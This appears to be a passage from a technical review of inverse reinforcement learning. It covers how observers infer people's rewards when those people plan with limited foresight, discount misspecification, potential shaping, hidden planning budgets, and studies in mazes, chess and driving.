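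Skalse and Abate also tried a looser standard, under which the inferred and true reward functions only need to have the same best policy. Inference with the Boltzmann model meets this standard for any planner that takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. Many careless people fit that description. A person with a planning limit may not, since the four-step visitor chose the worse of the two exits every time.

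The other two standard models are no more robust to error. The model that assumes perfect planning tolerates none. The maximum causal entropy model, which treats people as if they earned a bonus for being unpredictable, tolerates only an error in the size of that bonus. None of the three tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition rule (the rule for where each action leads).

### Potential shaping

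The result about discounting comes from a way of changing rewards without changing behaviour, called potential shaping:

R₂(s,a,s′) = R₁(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here R₁ is the original reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, and R₂ is the new one. Φ is any function that gives each state a number, called its potential. R₂ adds the discounted potential of the state the person enters and subtracts the potential of the state they leave. Each step's subtraction cancels what the previous step added, so only the potential of the starting state is left. That potential is the same whichever action the person takes, so every action's long-run value changes by the same amount and the person has no reason to choose differently.

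The cancellation works only if the formula includes the discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, explain this with a task in which a person can go straight to the end or pass through one place on the way. Suppose that place is a hall and the direct route is worth 5. The table shows the value of going through the hall under four reward functions.

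| Reward for entering the hall, then for leaving it | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.89 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 10 | 9 | 8.9 | 8 |
| 90, then −90 | 9 | 9.9 | 18 |
| −90, then 110 | 9 | 7.9 | −2 |
| −900, then 1,010 | 9 | −1.1 | −92 |

An observer who assumes γ = 0.9 can't tell these reward functions apart, because all of them make the hall worth 9 and so predict the same behaviour. But if the person's discount factor is really 0.89, the last reward function makes the direct route better. An observer who happened to pick that function would get the person's preference backwards because of an error of 0.01 in γ.

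In 2024, Skalse and Abate proved that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee nearly correct conclusions, contrary to what they had presumed in their 2023 paper. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where the orders are opposite. Almost any two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one, except in tasks where actions don't affect what happens next.

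A similar argument applies to beliefs about how the world responds. Suppose a lever delivers prize A or prize B, and the observer thinks the two are equally likely. At those odds, the lever is worth 1 on average whether A is worth 2 and B is worth nothing, or the reverse. If the lever really delivers A nine times out of ten, it is worth 1.8 on average in the first case and 0.2 in the second. A smaller error about the odds has the same effect if the prizes' values are larger and more opposed. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends this result to every model that computes a person's choices from the true long-run values of their actions.

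The result about beliefs applies to people in unfamiliar places. Someone who leaves a wall out of their mental picture of a maze is planning with the wrong transition rule, and an observer who assumes they know the maze is making the kind of error that the standard models aren't robust to.

Knowing a person's planning limit can sometimes reduce the ambiguity. A visitor who considers only the next reward would take the direct route if the hall's rewards were 0 and then 10, but would enter the hall if they were 90 and then −90. A full planner with γ = 0.9 would behave the same way in both cases. Potential shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps, and the result of a short search depends on when the reward arrives.

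### How much a worst-case theorem proves

These theorems concern guarantees, and a single pair of implausible reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. The reward function that reversed the preference in the hall, for example, subtracted 900 points for entering and added 1,010 for leaving, and few people have preferences like that.

Suppose the observer knows that entering the hall is worth between −10 and 10 points. Every reward function that makes the hall route worth 9 at γ = 0.9 makes it worth between about 8.8 and 9.0 at γ = 0.89. The direct route is worth 5, so this small error doesn't reverse the preference. The size of the error matters again when rewards are limited in this way, because if the person's discount factor is really 0.5, the hall route could be worth as little as 0.6 and the observer could get the preference backwards.

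Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards can remove their negative results. If only one step in the task carries a reward, for example, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best. But the restriction has to be true of the person being observed, so an observer who assumes that nobody has strong feelings about the hall will misread a visitor who does.

The theorems show that an observer can't justify using a wrong model just because the error is small. The observer also needs a reason to think that the true rewards are ordinary ones. Published estimates of how steeply people discount vary widely, as Skalse and Abate point out, so errors much larger than 0.01 are likely in practice. Skalse and Abate did not test any people, and the theorems don't show how often inference goes wrong for real people.

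They also proved a result about small errors in the observed behaviour itself. Under the Boltzmann model, someone who slightly prefers left acts almost identically to someone who slightly prefers right, so a small error in measuring how often a person goes left can reverse the inferred preference. Observers always work from a limited number of choices, so their measurements contain some error of this kind.

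### Patience and preference in economics

Economists met the same problem earlier, in models that infer what people want from a series of choices. Rawat and Rust trace the proofs back to the 1990s. The aim is to use a person's policy to recover their reward function, discount factor and beliefs about what each action leads to. In a task with ten states and four actions, the policy contains 30 independent numbers, while the three unknowns contain 431 by Rawat and Rust's count.

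Patience and preference can trade off. For example, a reward of 10 on the fifth step is worth about 6.6 at the start to someone with a discount factor of 0.9, and a reward of 16 on that step is also worth about 6.6 to someone with a discount factor of 0.8. On the second step, the two rewards would be worth 9 and 12.8. An observer could therefore tell these people apart by changing the delay, but only by assuming that the reward stays the same.

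Rawat and Rust give an extreme example of a perfect fit from which we learn nothing. If the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, the model reproduces the person's behaviour exactly. In the same way, a reward function that gives the museum visitor a point for each move they made fits those moves exactly. But the model's predictions can fail once actions lead somewhere new.

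Economists usually solve the problem by fixing some of the unknowns. They assume that people's beliefs are correct, set the discount factor themselves, and treat the reward for one action in each state as known. For example, researchers in a 2026 study of people who read serialised fiction set the reward for giving up on a story to zero. Rawat and Rust call this sort of assumption "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong, the model still fits perfectly but the estimated rewards are wrong.

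Other results in their survey are more encouraging. Under some restrictions on rewards, correct beliefs are enough to identify the discount factor. Observing several experts who plan over different horizons can identify both rewards and discount factors. Some predictions about new situations are also the same for every reward function that fits, so an observer can make them without knowing which function is right. But these methods generally assume that people solve the planning problem they face, which a beginner in a new maze may not do.

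### People who are still learning

A beginner also learns while being observed. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning which actions lead to reward.

They first considered a learner whose average loss per step, compared with acting optimally, shrinks towards zero. An observer can eventually work out which action is best by guessing that it is the one the learner took last. But the observer can't recover the sizes of the rewards, because a learner who has settled on the best action reveals no more about them than a perfect planner does.

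The second kind of learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates that get closer to the true values over time. As with other Boltzmann choosers, the observer can recover the sizes of the rewards from how often this learner takes each action, but only if the observer knows β and the rewards' total.

Neither result covers a lasting planning limit. Both kinds of learner improve until they reach the best course or a noisy version of it, but a visitor who never searches far enough to find a prize may keep missing it. The guarantees also improve with time, but an observer of a first attempt sees only the early moves, when the learner's estimates are worst.

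### Keeping every reward function that fits

Another response to the ambiguity is to return a set of possible reward functions instead of a single one, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does. The observer states a limit on how far each person's behaviour could fall short of the best possible. The set then contains every reward function under which nobody exceeds their limit.

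Suppose the observer knows that coffee is worth 3 points to the museum visitor and assumes that the visitor's choice falls at most 2 points short of the best option. If the visitor chooses coffee over the painting, the observer concludes that the painting is worth at most 5. If a second visitor with the same tastes and the same limit chooses the painting over coffee, the painting must be worth at least 1. Adding people can shrink the set of possible values but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that the set can narrow to the right answer even if no one in the group behaves almost perfectly, as long as the group's behaviour is varied enough.

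This method doesn't require a theory of why people make mistakes, but it does require the stated limits to be correct. The visitor who looks one room ahead falls short by 7 when they give up a painting worth 10 for a coffee worth 3. An observer who allows a shortfall of only 2 rules out the painting's true value, while allowing 7 keeps it along with every other value up to 10. To choose a sensible limit, the observer has to know how much value a visitor could lose by searching only a short way ahead in this building, which again takes some knowledge of how the visitor plans.

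The set can also contain useless reward functions. One that makes everything equally good is compatible with any behaviour, because all behaviour is then optimal. Kim and colleagues therefore add rules for choosing a reward function from the set.

### Evidence that can break the tie

Observers can record pauses and glances as well as choices, but these extra records don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. A planner that follows a fixed list of moves could also follow a fixed list of pauses and glances. The records help only if the observer assumes something about how pauses and glances relate to thinking. Such assumptions are often easier to check than assumptions about what people want.

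The most direct way to tell a planning limit from a preference is to use a task whose reward is already known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that set the reward at 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. This let the researchers infer what players believed about their chances from the direction of their serves. Researchers can similarly study planning by paying people for points and attributing their mistakes to how they plan. They can then use the estimated model of planning to infer rewards in another task.

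That last step assumes that people plan the same way in both tasks. In the Tower of London data that Zhang and colleagues analysed, planning depth varied more between puzzles than between people, so an estimate from one puzzle may not apply to another. People may also care about things the researchers didn't pay for, such as finishing early.

A second method keeps the prizes and distances fixed but makes the search harder, as in the two mazes with an orange and a blue star. In the museum example, an experimenter could add side doors to the corridor on the map. A visitor who prefers coffee chooses it on both maps, while one who prefers the painting but searches only briefly switches to coffee on the harder map. Marking the route to the painting should then bring the second visitor back to it. Because a marked route might also look like a recommendation, a careful experimenter would mark the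 route to the café too.

Rawat and Rust cite a related proof from economics that observing the same agent in two environments identifies its rewards up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two. The proof relies on the agent planning equally well in both. By contrast, an experiment that makes the search harder changes how well people can plan but not what they want.

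Response times are harder to interpret. A long pause before choosing coffee suggests that the visitor tried to find the painting and gave up, since someone who doesn't care about paintings has no reason to study the route to one. But people also tend to hesitate between options they like about equally. In the mazes of Kryven and colleagues, longer first pauses were modestly correlated with choices that suggested more planning. Timing choices across routes of different lengths would be more informative than timing a single choice. If the visitor is searching, the pause should grow with the length of the route until the route exceeds their planning limit, and then level off.

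Records of what people looked at are the most direct evidence for telling a planning limit from a preference. Suppose the museum visitor is equally likely to love paintings or to be indifferent to them, and that six visitors in ten never check the second room, whatever their tastes. Anyone who loves paintings and checks the room goes to the painting, and everyone else has coffee. A choice of coffee on its own favours indifference by 1 to 0.6, or about 1.7 to 1. If the record shows that the visitor never checked the room, the odds return to even, but if it shows that they checked and still had coffee, they must be indifferent.

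The click experiments suggest that this can work well. People almost always took the best route given the rewards they had revealed, so an observer could have treated them as nearly perfect choosers among those rewards. But tastes also affect where people look. If 40% of painting lovers and 80% of everyone else skip the second room, then skipping it is 2-to-1 evidence that a visitor is indifferent to paintings. And when everything is in plain view, a glance at a painting doesn't prove that the visitor included it in a plan.

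### Learning the planner from data

The observer could also have a computer learn the planner, without assuming in advance which limits people have. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah and colleagues tried this with a differentiable planner, a planning program that a computer can adjust gradually until its output matches a person's behaviour. They learned the planner and the reward function in separate steps.

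Learning the planner could give modestly better estimates of reward than assuming the wrong bias. But a differentiable planner only approximates an exact one, and switching to it reduced accuracy far more than learning the bias improved it. Shah and colleagues concluded that, for the foreseeable future, observers would need to combine flexible learning with what researchers already know about human biases.

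More accurate differentiable planners would reduce that loss but would not solve the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. A program flexible enough to learn any planner can also learn one that picks the worst room. The program still needs some tasks with known rewards, or an assumption that people are usually trying to do well, before it can treat a visitor's coffee as a mistake.

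## Reward inference that models limited planning

Most researchers who want to allow for planning limits choose a kind of limit, write it into the assumed planner, and infer its strength together with what the person wants, instead of having a computer learn the planner from scratch. Different combinations of planner and preferences can still explain the same behavior, but this approach lets the observer explain a repeated mistake without concluding that the person wanted the result.

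### False beliefs and temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, inferred preferences using a model of people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation. In one example, Alice walks across a small town to get lunch. She takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café, but passes a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. The same chain has a branch nearer to her starting point, so her route was poor whichever food she prefers.

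Hyperbolic discounting can explain the route. It divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how steeply the person discounts. A reward's value drops sharply over the first few steps and slowly after that, so rewards within reach are especially tempting. Suppose k = 1, and lunch at the café is worth 11 points to Alice and a donut 6. The nearer donut shop is four steps away and the café is seven. The second donut shop is on the way to the café, two steps before it. At the start, the café is worth 11/8, or about 1.38, and the nearer donut shop 6/5, or 1.2, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the second donut shop, a donut is worth the full 6 and the café only 11/3, or about 3.7, so she stops for a donut.

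Alice is naive, meaning she expects to weigh rewards later as she weighs them now. Beth has the same tastes but foresees that she would give in. She takes an eight-step route that avoids the second donut shop, because a café eight steps away is worth 11/9, or about 1.22, which is more than 1.2.

A short search tends to make people change course in the opposite way from Alice. She gives up a larger reward when a smaller one is close, whereas a person who plans three steps ahead may give up a small reward when a larger one comes within those three steps.

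The observer considers many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and random error, and uses Bayes' rule to judge how well each explains the route. Beth, for example, may have taken her detour to avoid donuts, but it also passes a closed noodle shop, so she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. When 71 people wrote their own explanations of one of the two routes, they mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, as the model predicted.

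Evans and colleagues also showed 50 people three trips in which someone chose the donut chain twice and the café once. Under a model without hyperbolic discounting, these choices imply that the person prefers donuts. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café, because the trip to the café looked like an attempt to avoid temptation. In the study, 54% of the participants also thought the person preferred the café. With only 50 people, that is statistically no different from an even split, so the agreement mainly shows that the evidence was ambiguous, both to the participants and under the model. The 0.59 also depends on how much random error the model assumes, and it rises when that amount is smaller.

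Agreement with human observers is a weak standard for judging these methods, since people may share a mistaken theory of how others choose. Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate the methods.

### Goals behind failed plans

Alice misjudges how she will choose later, but she has no trouble following a route to its end in her head. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models people who have trouble doing this. The model's planner first draws a random search budget, the number of situations it will examine. It then searches in whichever direction looks closest to the goal, with some randomness. When the budget runs out, it goes to the last situation it examined and plans again from there. It uses a rough estimate of the remaining distance, so it can head for a goal far beyond the situations it has examined.

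The estimate can also lead it into a trap. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used mazes with three gems, locked doors, and keys that each open only one door. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of maze to test how people interpret a failure. In one maze, a player who wants a red gem behind two doors spends a key on the first door without collecting the other keys, then gets stuck at the second. The 18 observers in the analysis recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened, although they could see that the player would never reach it.

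The Boltzmann model leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose that by opening the door, a player who wants the yellow gem loses 2 points in wasted steps, while a player who wants the red gem loses all 10 points that it is worth. With β = 1, the first player opens the door with probability 0.12 and the second with probability 0.00005, so an open door favours yellow by about 2,600 to 1. Alanqary and colleagues used β = 0.125, which matched people's judgements best and was the lowest value they tried. At that β, the open door in this example favours yellow by only 2 to 1. Even with β that low, the model's probability for the red gem fell when the door opened in their maze.

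Their own model allows for limited planning and for slips in carrying out a plan. In a second task, where players stacked lettered blocks to spell a word, it also allowed for temporary confusion about the goal, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear". Its inferences correlated with the average human judgement at 0.87 in the mazes and 0.86 in the block task.

The Boltzmann model was adequate for some mistakes. In the mazes, it matched people slightly better than the full model when the player only took a few wrong steps. It also did well in the block task when players planned badly, probably because they undid those mistakes within an action or two. An observer therefore gains most from modelling a planning limit when the limit has lasting effects, such as when a player uses up a key.

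In an earlier pilot study with eight observers, the method of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues correlated with human judgements at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model. The difference between the methods was less clear when they were scored against the true goals of simulated players. Three-quarters of the way through the gem mazes, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method ranked the true goal first 74% of the time. A Boltzmann version did so 80% of the time, although it had the unfair advantage of being given in advance the situations the player would visit. However, the Boltzmann version gave the true goal a typical probability of only 0.42, compared with 0.61 for the other method.

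### A hidden planning budget

These goal studies used the same planner settings for every player. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, by Athul Paul Jacob, Abhishek Gupta and Jacob Andreas, describes a way to infer how much each person plans.

The method starts from an anytime search, which gives a usable answer whenever it stops. For example, a person can look one step ahead, then two, then three, and after each round name the move that looks best so far.

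The budget is the number of rounds the person completes before acting. The observer can't see it, and it may change from one move to the next, so the model gives each person their own distribution over budgets. To find the probability of an action, the observer adds up over every budget the person might have had:

P(a|s) = Σ_b p(b) × P(a|s,R,b)

Here p(b) is the probability that the person stops after b rounds. The last term is the probability that a b-round search would choose action a in state s if the reward function were R. A computer then adjusts R and p(b) together to maximize the probability of the observed actions. Considering every budget up to 20 takes no more searching than considering 20 alone, because a 20-round search includes all the shorter ones.

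The maze with two exits shows how this can help. The visitor plans four steps ahead and takes the near exit, and the observer wants to know whether the prize at the far exit, six steps away, is worth 10 or 2. Suppose the observer thinks the visitor is equally likely to always plan four steps ahead or always plan six. The table compares this observer with one who uses the Boltzmann model, both with β = 1.

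| What the observer has seen | Boltzmann model | Hidden budget |
|---|---|---|
| Near exit, once | 55 to 1 for 2 | 2 to 1 for 2 |
| Near exit, three times | 160,000 to 1 for 2 | 2 to 1 for 2 |
| The same three visits, then the far exit once it is four steps away | 7,800 to 1 for 2 | 11 to 1 for 10 |

Repeated visits to the same maze barely change the second observer's conclusion, because a short search can explain them all. The fourth visit changes that conclusion, because only a valuable prize and a short search together explain all four choices well. The observer needs to see the visitor in mazes of different difficulty, and the method can't compensate for data without this variety.

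### From simulated mazes to human chess

Jacob and colleagues first tested the method in mazes with five exits. They simulated five agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and used a known formula to estimate the value of the position where the search ended. The hidden-budget model predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model. Models with a fixed search depth predicted 16% at a depth of 20 and 5% at a depth of 0.

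All of these data were synthetic, and the agents planned exactly as the hidden-budget model assumes, so the result shows that the method can work when its assumptions are true. The comparison also looks harsh, because every competing method scored below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among the four directions.

The model recovered the agents' budgets almost perfectly but their rewards less accurately. The researchers suggest that its remaining errors in predicting moves came entirely from errors in the estimated rewards, but some must have come from randomness in the agents' choices. They did not report how close the estimated rewards were to the true ones, the result that matters most for reward inference.

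The researchers next studied human chess games, modeling players' planning as Monte Carlo tree search. This method grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, exploring promising moves more heavily. The budget was the number of positions added to the tree. The researchers trained a network on about 6 million moves to identify likely moves and evaluate positions. They then estimated budgets from a set of about 75,000 moves for which they knew the players' ratings and time limits.

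The model predicted 44.17% of moves when budgets were estimated separately for players of different strength. The best alternative, which varied how far players trusted the search over their first instinct, predicted 43.77%. A search with a fixed budget of 100 predicted 43.64%, and a network that imitated human moves without searching predicted 42.06%. Most of the gain over imitation therefore came from including a search, and inferring the budget added about half a percentage point.

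The estimated budgets varied sensibly, with larger budgets for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in games with more time. But every player in the model judges positions equally well, so a real player who judges them better could appear to search more.

We also learn little about inferring preferences from chess, because everyone in the data wants to win. The researchers took that reward as known and inferred only how the players planned.

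### Foresight that changes with the situation

Kim and colleagues (2026) inferred rewards from human behaviour in road crossing and overtaking while allowing for limited foresight. Their method trains several planners that share one reward function. The planners add up rewards over 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps in the road crossing, and over 12, 16, 20 or 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds) in the driving game. Each planner uses its own learned estimate of the rewards after that.

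A separate program then learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation. The predicted probability of an action is

P(a|s) = Σ_h p(h|s) × π_h(a|s)

where π_h is the policy of the planner that adds up rewards over h steps, and p(h|s) is its weight in state s. The formula has the same shape as the one for a hidden budget, but here the weights depend on the situation. Someone about to step in front of a car may plan differently from the same person on the pavement.

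The table shows the share of people's actions each method predicted correctly in episodes that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward inference | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Several depths, same mixture throughout an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Several depths, mixture changes with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
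| Pure imitation, no rewards | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| Simple rule based on time to collision | 48.5% | 79.4% |

Letting the mixture change with the situation added 3.0 percentage points on the road crossing and 4.3 in the driving game. These are the best estimates of the effect of variable foresight, because the fixed-mixture method uses the same planners. On the road crossing, the largest gain came from replacing the standard method with one that uses a single planning depth. That change also removed a potential-shaping term from the learned reward, so the shorter horizon may not account for the whole gain.

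The two methods inferred similar rewards, but the standard method predicted actions less well. Its main weakness in these tasks may therefore be in how it turns rewards into predicted actions.

Pure imitation predicted actions better than either method of reward inference. In the driving game, the simple collision rule also outperformed both methods, which suggests that much of the driving was easy to predict without modeling what people wanted. Inferred rewards should be more useful when the task changes, but the held-out episodes used the same two tasks with new maps and traffic patterns.

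The estimates of foresight are also less reliable than the predictions. In the driving game, estimates of how much each person's foresight changed near another car barely agreed between repeated runs (0.17 to 0.28, where 1 is full agreement). In the road-crossing task, people whose estimated foresight varied more tended to report less anxiety (correlation −0.30). The correlation weakened to −0.23 and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for task scores.

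### Inattention, road routes and consistent habits

A person's limit may lie in what they notice. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee and colleagues infer which objects a driver tends to overlook. Their model starts from the construal idea of Ho and colleagues, in which a person includes a detail if it is useful enough to justify the effort. It then adds a bias for or against noticing each type of object:

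P(c) ∝ exp(value(c) + Σ λ_i n_i)

Here c is the driver's simplified picture of the road, n_i is the number of objects of type i in that picture, and λ_i is the bias, which is negative for objects the driver tends to ignore.

The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases and tried to recover those biases from their routes. They succeeded fairly well for ice and traffic cones but less well for parked cars. Hitting a parked car lost 100 points, while the biases ranged only from −50 to 50, so noticing the cars was usually worthwhile whatever the bias. The bias therefore had little effect on the route and was harder to infer from it.

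The method also recovered the biases of simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes taken from real recordings, using the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving for each. But the researchers simulated all the behaviour and treated the rewards as known. They leave inferring rewards and attention together to later work.

The Google Maps study mentioned at the start is by far the largest to include a horizon in reward inference. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) assumed that travellers choose with some randomness for a fixed number of road segments and then follow the best route to their destination. A horizon of ten segments predicted routes most accurately, and training was 70% faster than with a standard method without a horizon.

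With this horizon, the assumed traveller still knows the best route all the way to the destination, unlike a traveller with a depth limit. Only the random variation stops after ten segments. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider all the routes within some distance and approximate the rest, but their evidence is slight. Their method beat the next-best form of reward inference by only 0.4% for cars and 0.2% for two-wheelers. The trips also came from people using the app's navigation, so the app had already done much of their planning.

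Laidlaw and Dragan don't specify a limit at all. Their Boltzmann policy distribution assumes only that people are consistent, and it applies the Boltzmann formula to whole policies:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. Someone can then settle on a slightly poor way of doing things and stick to it.

In the maze with two exits, suppose the visitor chooses once between always taking the near exit and always taking the far one, and the observer scores each policy by what it earns per visit. With β = 1, the first visit favours the lower value of the far prize by 55 to 1, just as it does under the ordinary Boltzmann model. Later visits add no evidence, because the visitor is only repeating that choice. The model therefore keeps a repeated mistake from misleading the observer further, but it doesn't reduce the effect of the first mistake.

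Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted players' actions no better than chance. The new model learned each player's habits during a game of less than three minutes and predicted their actions almost as well as an imitation model trained on other people's games. Laidlaw and Dragan knew the rewards in advance and did not test whether better prediction improves reward inference, though they expect it to.

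### More computation and new assumptions

Whether modelling a planning limit adds or saves computation depends on what the observer would otherwise have to calculate. Kim and colleagues needed 4.0 to 4.4 times as much processor time per training round as the standard method, because they trained a separate planner for each depth. In the gem mazes, the method of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues took 0.9 seconds per observed step on average, while the standard Boltzmann method took 154 seconds and didn't reach a usable answer. The Boltzmann method has to work out the best action everywhere in the maze for every possible goal, while an observer who assumes a short search only has to extend a few partial plans. But in a taxi task with only 125 situations, the Boltzmann method was about 16 times faster.

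All of these methods take a lot of computation when the observer can't list the possible goals. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, tried to infer the aim of a household task from one to three demonstrations, so that a robot could carry it out in a different room. An AI model proposed aims as short programs, and a planner scored how sensible the demonstration would have been under each. Scoring each proposal exactly would have required solving a great many long planning problems, so they used a faster approximation. The robot's success rate was 34 percentage points higher with one demonstration, and 28 points higher with three, than with methods that did not score aims this way.

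Modeling people as limited planners also adds an assumption that may be wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the effect of a wrong assumption by simulating players who estimated the remaining distance differently from the way the observer assumed. In a block-stacking task, the observer's accuracy fell from 87% to 43% when the players used a cruder estimate, partly because those players also behaved more randomly. In the gem mazes, its accuracy rose from 73% to 90% when the players used a better estimate than the observer assumed. So an observer with the wrong model of planning may still do well when people plan better than the model assumes, but it may not with beginners.

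Earlier simulations suggested that an observer gains a good deal from identifying the kind of planning limit, even without getting its details right. With a newcomer, however, several kinds are plausible at once, such as a short search, an incomplete mental picture or poor judgement of positions. Alanqary and colleagues found that, in the block task, the version of their model without slips of action did worst of those they compared, even though it still allowed for short planning. But each kind of mistake added to the model gives the observer another way to explain a choice without learning anything about the person's preferences.

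### Tests against known human rewards

Few of these studies compare an inferred human reward with a known one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues came closest, applying their method to 30 attempts by each of five people whose goals they knew. Three-quarters of the way through an attempt, the method ranked the right goal first 79% of the time in the gem mazes, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in the block task, which had five. This was clearly better than guessing, even though nobody knew how these people planned. But they tested only their own method on these attempts, so the results don't show how much modelling limited planning helped. Picking a goal from a short list is also easier than estimating how much each outcome is worth.

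In a fuller test, the experimenter would pay people different amounts for prizes in unfamiliar mazes and hide those amounts from the observer. Some valuable prizes would have to lie farther away than a short search would reach, since the methods differ most there. The observer would estimate the amounts with the Boltzmann model and with each model of limited planning. The experimenter could then compare the estimates with the amounts paid, and check which method best predicted people's choices once the routes were marked.
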